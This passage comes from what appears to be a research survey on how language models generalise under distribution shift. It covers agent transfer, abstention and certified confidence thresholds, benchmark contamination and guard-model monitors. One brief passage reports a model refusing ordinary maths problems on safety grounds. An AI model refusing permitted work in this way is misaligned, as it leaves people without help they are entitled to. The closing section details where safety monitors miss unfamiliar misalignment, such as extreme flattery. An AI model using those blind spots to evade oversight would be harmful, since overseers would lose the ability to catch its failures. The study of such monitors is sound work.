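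| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change in that environment | Average change in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both properties, while the other two environments are low on at least one. Realism didn't help, since the agent did better on SciWorld after training on abstract Sokoban than after training on ALFWorld, which looks much more like SciWorld.

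This is weak evidence because there are only four environments, and many pairs of properties would fit four points. Liu and colleagues call the results indicative rather than conclusive. The planning measure also partly reflects how often the starting model fails, since every failure counts as 50 steps.

The table also suggests a simpler explanation, that agents lose more in other environments when they learn more in training. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, which nearly doubled its gain in Sokoban. Its average loss in other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, equal to the WebShop agent's loss but still smaller than the ALFWorld agent's. So the amount learned matters, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between training environments.

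They then added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the environment descriptions in about half of the training attempts, leaving the tasks and rewards unchanged. Across 15 comparisons covering two starting models, success in other environments rose in 11, fell in three and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Adding these distractions takes almost no extra work, so it's worth trying. But 14 of the 15 scores were still below the starting point, so the distractions reduced the damage without producing much positive transfer. The results also don't establish that the length of the descriptions explains the original ranking, since distractions could help by making the environment harder to memorise.

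Written reasoning also seems to affect transfer. Liu and colleagues trained agents on ALFWorld and tested them on WebShop. The success rate was 30.5% for an agent that used reasoning and 1.0% for one trained and tested without it. On Sokoban, however, the agents without reasoning did better in three of five comparisons. Because these agents were also tested without reasoning, the results don't separate worse transfer from the handicap of acting without reasoning.

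### Agents that learn on the job

An agent can also adapt after training ends, by keeping notes on its environment. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this in a game where it crosses a map with holes, using four buttons whose directions it has to discover. The directions stay the same for a sequence of tasks, and the agent updates its notes after each task. Training raised its success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task of a sequence and from 28% to 76% on the fourth, when it had notes from the earlier tasks.

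The trained agent also did better in two environments it had never trained in, one where it combines elements using unknown recipes and one that simulates a computer terminal. In the terminal environment, it did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on early ones, so it wasn't benefiting from its notes, probably because the tasks had little to do with one another. It did improve over repeated attempts at the same task. Chen, Shi and colleagues say they don't yet know what caused the improvement. They also trained a 27B model, but tested it only on new versions of its training environments.

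*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) presents seven environments built from text games, in which all the tasks in a sequence share a hidden pattern. In one game, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always 137 or 793, so an agent that notices this can stop searching the whole range. The paper reports that reinforcement learning on these sequences also helped in held-out environments. This suggests that agents can learn a general habit of looking for patterns, at least in small text games.

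### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than supervised fine-tuning?

An influential claim from 2025 was that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, leads it to memorise, while reinforcement learning leads to skills that generalise. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that the comparisons behind this claim often differed in data quality, training procedure and the ability of the starting model. Many also tested whether a model kept its old skills, which is different from improving on new tasks.

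*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning more fairly by matching the number of training samples. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a single source generalised worse than reinforcement learning, though answers from a model already tuned by reinforcement learning worked much better than answers from Qwen3-14B. With a suitable mixture of the two sources and as many samples as reinforcement learning used, supervised fine-tuning did as well or better. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come largely from the amount and variety of its data. However, getting the best supervised data still required reinforcement learning, because some of the answers came from a model tuned that way.

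Hossain and Karmaker also compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same models and documents, and supervised fine-tuning did better on every task. For Qwen-3-8B, F1 on conflicting passages was 50.8 with supervised fine-tuning and 39.5 with GRPO. But they trained on all three domains for this comparison and ran the held-out test only for supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown which method's performance would drop less on unseen peer reviews.

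## Do models abstain when they should under a shift?

Models often don't abstain when they should. In a new domain, a model can answer nearly as many questions as before but get a much larger share of them wrong.

A system can abstain in two ways. In selective prediction, the model always produces an answer, and a separate rule withholds it if a confidence measure is too low. Alternatively, the model itself can write that it doesn't know. These methods can fail for different reasons, so a good result for one is only weak evidence that the other works.

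### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system answers the set A out of N inputs,

coverage = |A| / N,

selective risk = (wrong answers in A) / |A|.

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers questions about its phones, and the company wants at most 10% of the answers to be wrong. On 1,000 labelled questions, the assistant meets this target if it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8. The company then lets the assistant answer questions about washing machines as well.

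| Confidence | Phone questions | Of these, wrong | Washing-machine questions | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 500 | 20 | 480 | 84 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 60 | 300 | 111 |
| Below 0.8 (withheld) | 200 | 100 | 220 | 132 |

On phones, the assistant answers 800 questions and gets 80 wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 10%. On washing machines, it answers 780 and gets 195 wrong, so coverage is 78% and selective risk is 25%. Coverage barely changes, so someone who tracked only coverage would miss the rise in errors.

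False abstention is the opposite mistake, declining a question the system should have answered. Here the threshold withholds 100 of the 820 correct phone answers (12%) and 88 of the 673 correct washing-machine answers (13%). These rates are nearly equal, so comparing them does not reveal a problem either. In tests that include unanswerable questions, the false abstention rate is usually the share of answerable questions that the model declines.

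A higher threshold would help, but not enough. At 0.9 the assistant would answer 48% of the washing-machine questions and get 17.5% of those wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Its area,

AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1,

where r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the area would equal the overall error rate e. If every right answer had a higher confidence than every wrong one, it would be e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e). For the phone questions, where e is 18%, these limits are 0.18 and 0.017.

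The area doesn't depend on the threshold. Even when two confidence scores have the same area, a threshold chosen in one domain can miss its target in a new domain by much more with one score than with the other.

### Why methods need comparing at equal coverage

A system can lower its selective risk just by answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first model gets 0.05% wrong and 4.95% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to answer, because the second might also be 99% correct on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. Even withholding answers at random reduces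 the number of wrong ones. A fair comparison requires adjusting the threshold until both models answer the same share of questions.

At a given coverage c, a method can reduce errors by answering better or by withholding the right things. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

selective risk = e₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) · G_dis.

Here e₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that a method corrects, divided by the number of questions answered, and G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model had got wrong. The assistant's answers don't change, so its G_ans is zero:

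phones: 0.18 / 0.80 − 0.25 · 0.50 = 0.10,

washing machines: 0.327 / 0.78 − 0.282 · 0.60 = 0.25.

G_dis rises from 50% to 60% in the new domain, partly because there are more errors to catch. But the assistant makes many more errors and withholds only slightly more answers.

Zhang and colleagues used this formula to compare thresholds with abstention training, which teaches a model to decline questions by itself. One such method, TruthRL, gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the model's own probabilities and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between several sampled answers. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it gave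 better answers to the questions it didn't decline.

They therefore trained models only to answer correctly and put a threshold on a probe afterwards. At equal coverage, this method's selective risk averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and the method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence less informative, so they had to refit the probe afterwards.

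A threshold is also easier to change when a new domain turns out to be harder. In theory, TruthRL's rewards make answering worthwhile whenever the chance p of being right is above 50%, since the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A reward of 0.8 for abstaining should raise that cutoff to 90%. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed.

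### Can a threshold come with a guarantee?

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) were the first to state the problem clearly for language models, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. Users ask questions unlike the training data, models tend to be overconfident on them, and the system has to answer as many as it can while staying accurate. Kamath and colleagues trained a second, small classifier to predict whether an answer is wrong from features such as the model's probabilities and the length of the text. The classifier did better when it was also trained on the model's mistakes in an unfamiliar domain, even one different from the test domain.

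More recent work also tries to certify the threshold by showing that the true error rate is probably below a target. The assistant's observed error rate of 10% on 800 phone answers could easily come from a true rate of 11%, so the observed rate alone isn't enough. The procedure below is a version of Learn-then-Test, as used in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

1. Split the labelled calibration data into two halves.
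2. On the first half, fit the confidence score and pick candidate thresholds, ordered from strict to permissive.
3. On the second half, apply the strictest threshold, count the answers n and the errors k, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, move on to the next threshold. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

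The upper bound is the error rate p at which the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers is δ, here 10%. With 200 answers, the most errors allowed is 14 (7%) for a target of 10% and five for a target of 5%.

Stopping at the first failure keeps the overall risk of a mistake at δ. The procedure tests a threshold only after all the stricter ones have passed, so it can't choose one that is too permissive unless the first such threshold passes by chance, which happens at most 10% of the time.

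All this assumes that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined examples is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not when the calibration questions are about phones and the test questions are about washing machines. A threshold certified on phone questions therefore guarantees a bound on the error rate only for phone questions. Using ten times as many phone questions would tighten the bound but not extend it to washing machines.

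In principle, the company could treat whole domains as the exchangeable units. If it fixed the assistant and the threshold and measured the selective risk on nine product lines, a tenth line drawn in the same way would have at most a 10% chance of having the highest risk of the ten. This guarantee is weak, and it fails if the company adds the tenth line because it is unusual.

### Certified thresholds in ten shifted environments

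Without exchangeability, only testing can show whether a certified threshold still holds. Saeed and colleagues tested thresholds on models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on news topics, film-review sentiment, yes-or-no reading questions and science exam questions. The models then averaged 78.5% and 91.4% accuracy, respectively, on these tasks. During calibration, they used two other datasets as examples of a shift, neither of which is among the test shifts.

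| Environment | Accuracy, 0.6B model | Accuracy, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' requests, 77 options | 19.2% | 56.3% |
| Topics of financial tweets, 20 options | 38.2% | 59.5% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 46.5% | 71.3% |
| News topics, imbalance ratio of 10 | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| News topics, imbalance ratio of 100 | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Requests to an assistant, half fitting none of the listed purposes | 71.5% | 86.2% |
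| Familiar tasks, options in a different order | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| Familiar tasks, options reworded | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Familiar tasks, a near-copy of an option added | 69.3% | 89.1% |
| Familiar tasks, right option removed | 0% | 0% |

The last environment makes every answer wrong, so the main comparison excludes it. The other nine environments, with three training runs each, give 27 tests per model. A violation is a test in which more than 10% of the answers were wrong.

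| Rule for answering | 0.6B: coverage | 0.6B: risk | 0.6B: violations | 4B: coverage | 4B: risk | 4B: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
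| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds | 32.8% | 5.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 3.8% | 2 |

The learned score comes from a small classifier that predicts errors, similar to the one in Kamath and colleagues' work. The classifier uses the spread of the probabilities, the margin between the two most likely options and the number of options. With a certified threshold, the learned score violated the target in 5 and 3 of the 27 tests.

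Conformal sets violated it in 14 and 9. In conformal prediction, the model returns a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Here, it answered only if the set had a single option. The guarantee applies to the sets, not to the error rate among the answers given, so these violations aren't surprising. The share of inputs answered was also 16 and 18 percentage points higher with conformal sets than with the learned score, so the two methods aren't compared at equal coverage.

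Within each environment, the learned score was no better than the highest probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the small model, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.228 for the learned score and 0.229 for the highest probability, which is also the score behind the conformal sets. Random abstention would give 0.358. On the larger model, the learned score was slightly worse, at 0.096 against 0.090. Saeed and colleagues suggest that its advantage comes from taking the number of options into account, since a probability of 0.6 means something different with 77 options than with four. This would let a single threshold work across more tasks.

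With δ at 10%, about 2.7 of 27 could fail even without a shift, so three to five violations are close to what a valid certificate would allow. But some of the tests were easy to pass. In a follow-up with one training run, the learned score accepted almost none of the banking requests or financial tweets for either model. A system that answers nothing can't violate an error target, and the averages in the table evidently count its risk as zero. With a target of 5%, the full system had no violations, but in five of six runs it certified no threshold and withheld every answer. Violation counts are therefore hard to interpret without coverage.

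Withholding all of the small model's answers on banking requests and financial tweets was probably right. Even its most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no good confidence threshold existed.

On MMLU, the models had the opposite problem. They were confidently wrong about many of its questions, which look much like the familiar science questions. In simulated streams that switched from familiar tasks to MMLU, the 4B model using the learned score answered 66.5% of the questions and got 16.0% of those wrong, and the error rate exceeded 10% in every stream. A confidence threshold can't catch confident errors, and it would have caught few of the errors made by the detectors of machine-written text that were nearly always confident and often wrong.

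The extra parts of the full system did little. They check whether the model was inclined to pick an option and, for the small model, whether its choice changes when the options are reordered. They also apply a stricter threshold to inputs that look unfamiliar, although unfamiliarity alone predicted errors little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. Among the rules that answered a useful share of inputs, a simpler one had the fewest violations. It certifies one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the two calibration shifts, then always applies the stricter one. On the 4B model, its coverage was 7.4 points lower than the full system's. Saeed and colleagues noticed this rule only when analysing the results, so they say it needs confirmation on other shifts.

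When the right option was missing, the full system withheld only about 40% of the answers. For the 4B model, the figure ranged from 14% to 72% across the three runs.

With labelled examples from the new domain, a threshold can be certified again. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three of the new domains in turn, then certified a separate threshold for each on 160 further examples. The small model then answered 44.5% of the assistant requests and the larger one 67.0%, with 4.5% and 3.5% of the answers wrong. With the old thresholds, the same fine-tuned models would have answered none of these requests. However, 160 examples is a small sample, and on the financial tweets the small model answered only about five of 400, two of them incorrectly.

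### Are the answered cases easier than the rest?

When a system can abstain, its accuracy is measured only on the questions it answers. If it skips the hard ones, its accuracy on the rest can be mistaken for robustness to the shift.

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect whether the reasoning that a language model wrote down actually produced its answer. They trained the detector to give the same result when the reasoning is reworded, translated, or generated by another model. It abstains when the reasoning is too unlike its training data, which happened in 51% of cases.

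Their risk-coverage figures suggest that the cases it did judge were easier than average:

| Coverage | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0% | 6.3% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 33.5% | 32.1% |

At 45% coverage, 20.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The overall error rate was 32.1%, so about 42% of the withheld verdicts must have been wrong. But the least familiar cases weren't the hardest. Going from 85% to 100% coverage lowered the error rate, so only about 24% of the verdicts on the last 15% of cases were wrong.

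The new detector judged only 49% of cases, while the detectors it was compared with judged all of them. The main score combines keeping a verdict when an edit is harmless with changing it when the edit matters. The published formula then multiplies the result by coverage, so the new detector can't score above 0.49. Its reported score is 0.72, against 0.67 for the best single competitor, so the reported figure evidently leaves out the penalty for abstaining. At an equal coverage of 70%, the new detector scored 0.64 and an ensemble of a simpler one scored 0.62, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

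Mohammad and colleagues also missed their target for the detector's usefulness. They had planned to certify an error rate of at most 25% while the detector judged at least 60% of the cases, but it judged only about 50%. Allowing an error rate of 30% raised this to 61%.

As a simple precaution, researchers can record the answers that the system withholds. They can then report its error rate on all cases and compare it with other systems on the same cases.

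### Training a model to decline, then holding out a domain

All the systems so far, apart from TruthRL, use a mechanism outside the model to withhold answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trains a model to decline in its own words and tests it with whole domains held out. Every question comes in four versions: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain, and an image from another domain. The model should answer the first version and decline the others. Answering one of the others as though the image supported the question counts as a mirage.

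| Model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Mirages, average over ten domains |
|---|---|
| Before training to decline | 45.0% |
| Full recipe, trained on all domains | 8.5% |
| Second stage only, trained on all domains (one run) | 15.2% |
| Second stage only, test domain held out | 9.0% |

Holding out the test domain made little difference on eight of the ten domains. The other two, both chest X-ray domains, accounted for more than half of the remaining mirages.

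The drawback was high false abstention on two other medical sets, at 59% on the held-out pathology images and 33% on a held-out set of medical exam questions, compared with an average of 15% for the full recipe across all ten domains. The mirage rate on pathology was lower when the domain was held out (8.9%) than with the full recipe (14.1%). This is weak evidence of improvement unless false abstention is equal, because a model that declines most questions will produce few mirages.

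False abstention also varied from 3.5% to 25.0% between training runs that differed only in their random seed, largely because some runs declined more readily than others. In a development test, adding a constant to the score of the token that begins a refusal lowered one run's false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose to 10.3%. At equal false abstention, the mirage rates of two runs differed by at most 2.7 points, down from 8.1 before the adjustment. So a model trained to decline can still have something like a threshold if users can access its token scores.

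Holding out a domain changes the subject of the questions but not the reasons for declining, because in every fold the model still trained on blank images and on both kinds of wrong image. In separate experiments, a model trained with only right and blank images declined every blank image but answered 92% of the wrong ones as if they were right. Training with the right images alone gave a rate of about 95%, so learning to decline blank images barely helped with wrong ones. Training the model to decline unanswerable questions about the right image didn't carry over either, and left the mirage rate at 77%. A stricter test would hold out one reason for declining at a time.

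### Questions that have no answer

Selective prediction mostly deals with questions that have an answer the model may get wrong, but some questions have no answer anyone could give. For example, if a vet has prescribed 5 mg of Prednisone per kilogram, nobody can tell the owner how much to give without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which the example comes from, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with about 35,000 questions. The reasons for abstaining included missing details, false premises, matters of opinion, questions nobody knows the answer to, and answers that had changed since the model's training.

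Some of the unanswerable questions were maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The onion problem would become just "How long will it take her to peel and sauté 100 onions?" The main measure was recall, the share of questions needing abstention on which the model abstained. Another language model judged whether each answer counted as abstaining, and it was right on 88% of a sample checked by people.

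Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing, with versions that hadn't had this training. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which they had trained most. Letting them reason at greater length raised their accuracy but generally lowered abstention further. Sometimes the written reasoning included doubts but the final answer was still definite.

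These models, among them GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The finding that a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at abstaining is more likely to last, because a model rewarded only for right answers gains nothing by abstaining.

Only part of this benchmark involves a distribution shift, most clearly the questions whose answers changed after the model's training data ended. On these questions, models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less, while on the maths problems with missing details they tended to abstain more. A single abstention score would hide this difference.

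Refusing on safety grounds is different from abstaining because an answer is likely to be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of Golikov and colleagues' scrambled maths problems, but those refusals don't show whether it could tell which problems it would have got wrong.

### How much does the prompt matter?

How often a model declines depends heavily on whether it is prompted to. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt raised abstention, though they doubt that it improves a model's reasoning about uncertainty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also measured how much worse a model did on answerable questions when prompted to decline, before any training to do so.

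| Prompt | Mirages | Declined with the right image |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to answer directly | 89.9% | – |
| With an instruction about abstaining | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Model first judges whether the image fits | 0.8% | 71.4% |

Every row uses the same weights. The last prompt makes the model decline most of the questions it should answer, but someone who tested only the unanswerable versions would miss this and conclude that the prompt had nearly solved the problem.

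An "unknown" option in a list of answers probably works in a similar way. Saeed and colleagues included "none of the above" in the options for the assistant requests, and the models often chose it correctly, though a model that always chose it would have been right half the time. On the familiar tasks, when the list had neither the right answer nor such an option, the full system let most of the wrong answers through. The two tests use different questions, so they don't isolate the effect of the option.

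To measure how offering an "unknown" option affects abstention, researchers would need to ask the same answerable and unanswerable questions with and without it. They would also need to keep the prompt and the form of the options the same in every domain. Otherwise, if one dataset offers "unknown" and another doesn't, a difference in abstention between them may come from the option rather than the shift.

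## Is the held-out domain really new to a pretrained model?

The held-out domain is usually not new to a pretrained model. Most of the tests so far held a domain out of fine-tuning, or out of a probe's training data, but the underlying language model had already trained on a large part of the web.

A domain can be new to pretraining, new to post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), or merely different from the other domains in the test, and each claim needs its own evidence.

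### New to pretraining

Pretraining corpora can run to trillions of tokens, and most companies don't publish theirs. Even with the whole corpus, a researcher has to decide what counts as overlap.

OLMo 2 is one of the few language models whose developers have published all the training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, needed texts that OLMo 2 had not trained on but that came from the same kinds of source. They measured each candidate text by its 13-grams, or runs of 13 consecutive tokens:

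η = (13-grams of the text that occur anywhere in the training corpus) / (all 13-grams of the text).

A text of 112 tokens contains 100 overlapping runs of 13 tokens. If it shares one 18-token passage with the corpus, six of those runs match, so η, the share of runs that match, is 6%. Shi, Xiang and colleagues kept a text only if η was below 20%, while an earlier benchmark had allowed up to 80%.

| Source of the texts | Average overlap of those kept |
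|---|---|
| Code | 9.31% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 8.33% |
| School maths problems | 6.65% |
| Chat and instruction data | 6.32% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 5.71% |
| General web pages | 4.07% |
| Academic papers | 3.11% |
| Data on preferred answers | 2.20% |
| Maths problems for reinforcement learning | 2.06% |
| Mean | 5.31% |

These figures cover only the texts that passed the filter, so ordinary text from the same sources probably overlaps more. No candidates passed from two other sources, arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code.

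A domain can have low overlap with the pretraining corpus and still be familiar to the model. The academic papers in the table share few long phrases with the corpus, but OLMo 2 was trained on a large collection of other academic papers. The filter can therefore support only the claim that the model hasn't seen these particular texts.

### Familiar topics and copied tasks

The effect of overlap between the pretraining data and the held-out domain depends on the kind of overlap. Suppose a company tests its assistant on questions about washing machines. If the pretraining data included many repair forums, the model will do better on the test and just as much better with real customers, but the company can conclude less from the score about domains that are new to the model. If the model trained on the test questions and their answers, the score is misleading, because the advantage disappears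 as soon as customers ask something else.

Copies of a test item can be hard to find because they may not share any of its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that use different words to pose the same task as a test item, or a more general one. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the post-training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. A program retrieved the training texts most similar to each test item, and a language model classified them as duplicates or not.

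They found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. Some duplication is expected in MBPP, since its exercises include common tasks such as flattening a nested list. The usual filters would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of them for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material related to one half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems written as stories, and tested it on the other half.

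| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, other half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies of the first half | 87.3% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates of the first half | 86.0% to 87.9% | 53.6% |
| The most similar texts that were not duplicates | 65.3% or 68.6% | 48.8% |

Similar texts made little difference, so a shared topic alone doesn't explain the gains. Duplicates raised scores even on problems that had no duplicate in the fine-tuning data. Deleting the test items with known copies may therefore not be enough to make a held-out domain new to the model. If the training data contain other items from the same benchmark, the model can still learn how the benchmark's problems work.

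The improvement on MuSR didn't extend to another set of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those, so that test was unlikely to show an improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on a second programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a general gain in skill.

To estimate the effect in practice, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 duplicates of problems from half of MuSR into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did after clean fine-tuning. Each duplicated problem had about as many duplicates as the researchers had estimated for a typical MBPP exercise in real data. But the duplicates made up 5% of the training data, which is a lot for one benchmark, so the effect in a real corpus could be smaller.

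### How much does pretraining contribute?

Researchers working on images raised this question earlier. In 2024, Yu and colleagues pointed out that most methods for unseen image domains start from a network already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet. They compared training the whole network on the source domains with training only its last layer. With photographs held out, training only the last layer gave 97.7% accuracy and training the whole network gave 97.4%, so training the other layers didn't help. With sketches held out, the figures were 45.9% and 77.1%. Of the two domains, only photographs resemble ImageNet, so they concluded that information about the photographs had leaked in through the pretrained weights.

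They recommend training from scratch or starting from a network pretrained on images without labels. On a set of pictures of household and office objects, training all of one such network scored 57.3%, compared with 43.4% for training only the last layer. With the usual ImageNet network, training only the last layer did better, by 67.9% to 65.5%. The reversal fits the leakage explanation, but features learned without labels may simply be less useful without further training. The remedy also doesn't carry over well to language models, which already learn from unlabelled text. That text may include labels anyway, such as a star rating printed next to a review on a web page.

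The cleanest way to measure the effect is to control the pretraining data. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models*, presented at ICML in 2026, does this for models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids. The researchers divided the proteins into training, validation and test sets so that no protein had a detectable evolutionary relative in another set. They used the same division for pretraining and for the later task of finding and labeling known segments in a protein. Then they let some of the test data overlap with the pretraining data and varied only the amount.

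Overlap substantially raised the share of segments that the models found in the test proteins, but it hardly changed their training loss or their results on the validation proteins. Developers who monitored only these two usual measures would not have noticed that the models had improved on the test set without improving in general.

*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) suggests that having enough similar proteins in a probe's own training data matters more than having them in the pretraining data. But the study compares natural and artificial proteins instead of changing what a model trains on, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of pretraining.

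Clean fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove an advantage from contaminated pretraining. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) trained small models on benchmark items early in a further round of pretraining, and the benefit faded as that round continued. The benefit grew again after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, to more than 2 points in all but one case. A researcher who finds no advantage in the pretrained model could therefore still get an inflated score after fine-tuning it.

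Training a small model from scratch on synthetic data avoids all these problems, but the results may say little about large models.

### New to post-training

It is much easier to keep a domain out of post-training than out of pretraining, because the datasets are smaller and researchers can run that stage themselves. Even so, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

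*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to guard models, which are classifiers that check an assistant's conversations for unsafe behaviour. Existing guard models have trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new one, and developers would soon add any new one to their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests these models on seven kinds of failure that the training set leaves out, such as extreme flattery.

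They acknowledge that the failures aren't new to a pretrained model, but argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly in post-training. This is plausible, though a model that has read about flattery may still recognise it more easily than a failure nobody has described.

To check that the training and test data were separate, Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of the property that defines each test set and asked whether sampled conversations had it. The model found the property in 93% to 100% of the test conversations and, depending on the property, in 0.3% to 7.8% of the guard models' training data. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to errors by the model. If the matches were real, 7.8% of the training set would be over 6,000 conversations. They also showed that the training and test conversations have similar lengths and reading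 levels, so a monitor can't use these features to tell them apart.

Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would set off the alarm. A guard model based on Gemma 2 9B then caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations, but an average of 31.3% across the seven new kinds. Their summary figure, the average over all eight test sets, was 38.8%.

Feng and colleagues next added two detectors of unfamiliar input. One uses the perplexity of the conversation. The other measures how far the guard model's activations h are from those for safe training conversations:

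distance(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the activations for safe training conversations and Σ is their covariance. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a direction where safe conversations vary little. The combined score is

guard score + λ · unfamiliarity score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so they never tuned it on the held-out failures.

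| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught, average over all eight test sets | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With activation distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With activation distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The two detectors together raised this average by 6.9 points. Across six guard models of different sizes, the gain ranged from 0.4 to 7.5 points. On the seven new kinds alone, the Gemma 2 9B model's average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

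The Swahili conversations are machine translations of safe English ones, and they show how much the nominal 1% false-positive rate depends on familiar input. If 5% of a company's harmless conversations were in Swahili, the monitor with both detectors would flag about 5.8% of all harmless conversations:

0.95 · 1% + 0.05 · 97.8% ≈ 5.8%.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the activation-distance detector solved most of the problem, and the detector caught no fewer failures. But this works by making Swahili familiar to the detector, so another unfamiliar language would probably need its own examples. The guard model's perfect score on Swahili is also hard to interpret, because MOOD has no unsafe conversations in Swahili and the model may not react to the language at all.

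### New compared with the other domains

A domain can be absent from post-training and still closely resemble one of the domains that remain. Fomin's probe, for example, caught far fewer direct requests for harmful content when a second dataset of such requests was also held out. A good score in an ordinary leave-one-domain-out test could therefore come from one similar source domain or from the combined variety of all the source domains.

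Feng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. For each held-out kind of failure i, they compared two approaches:

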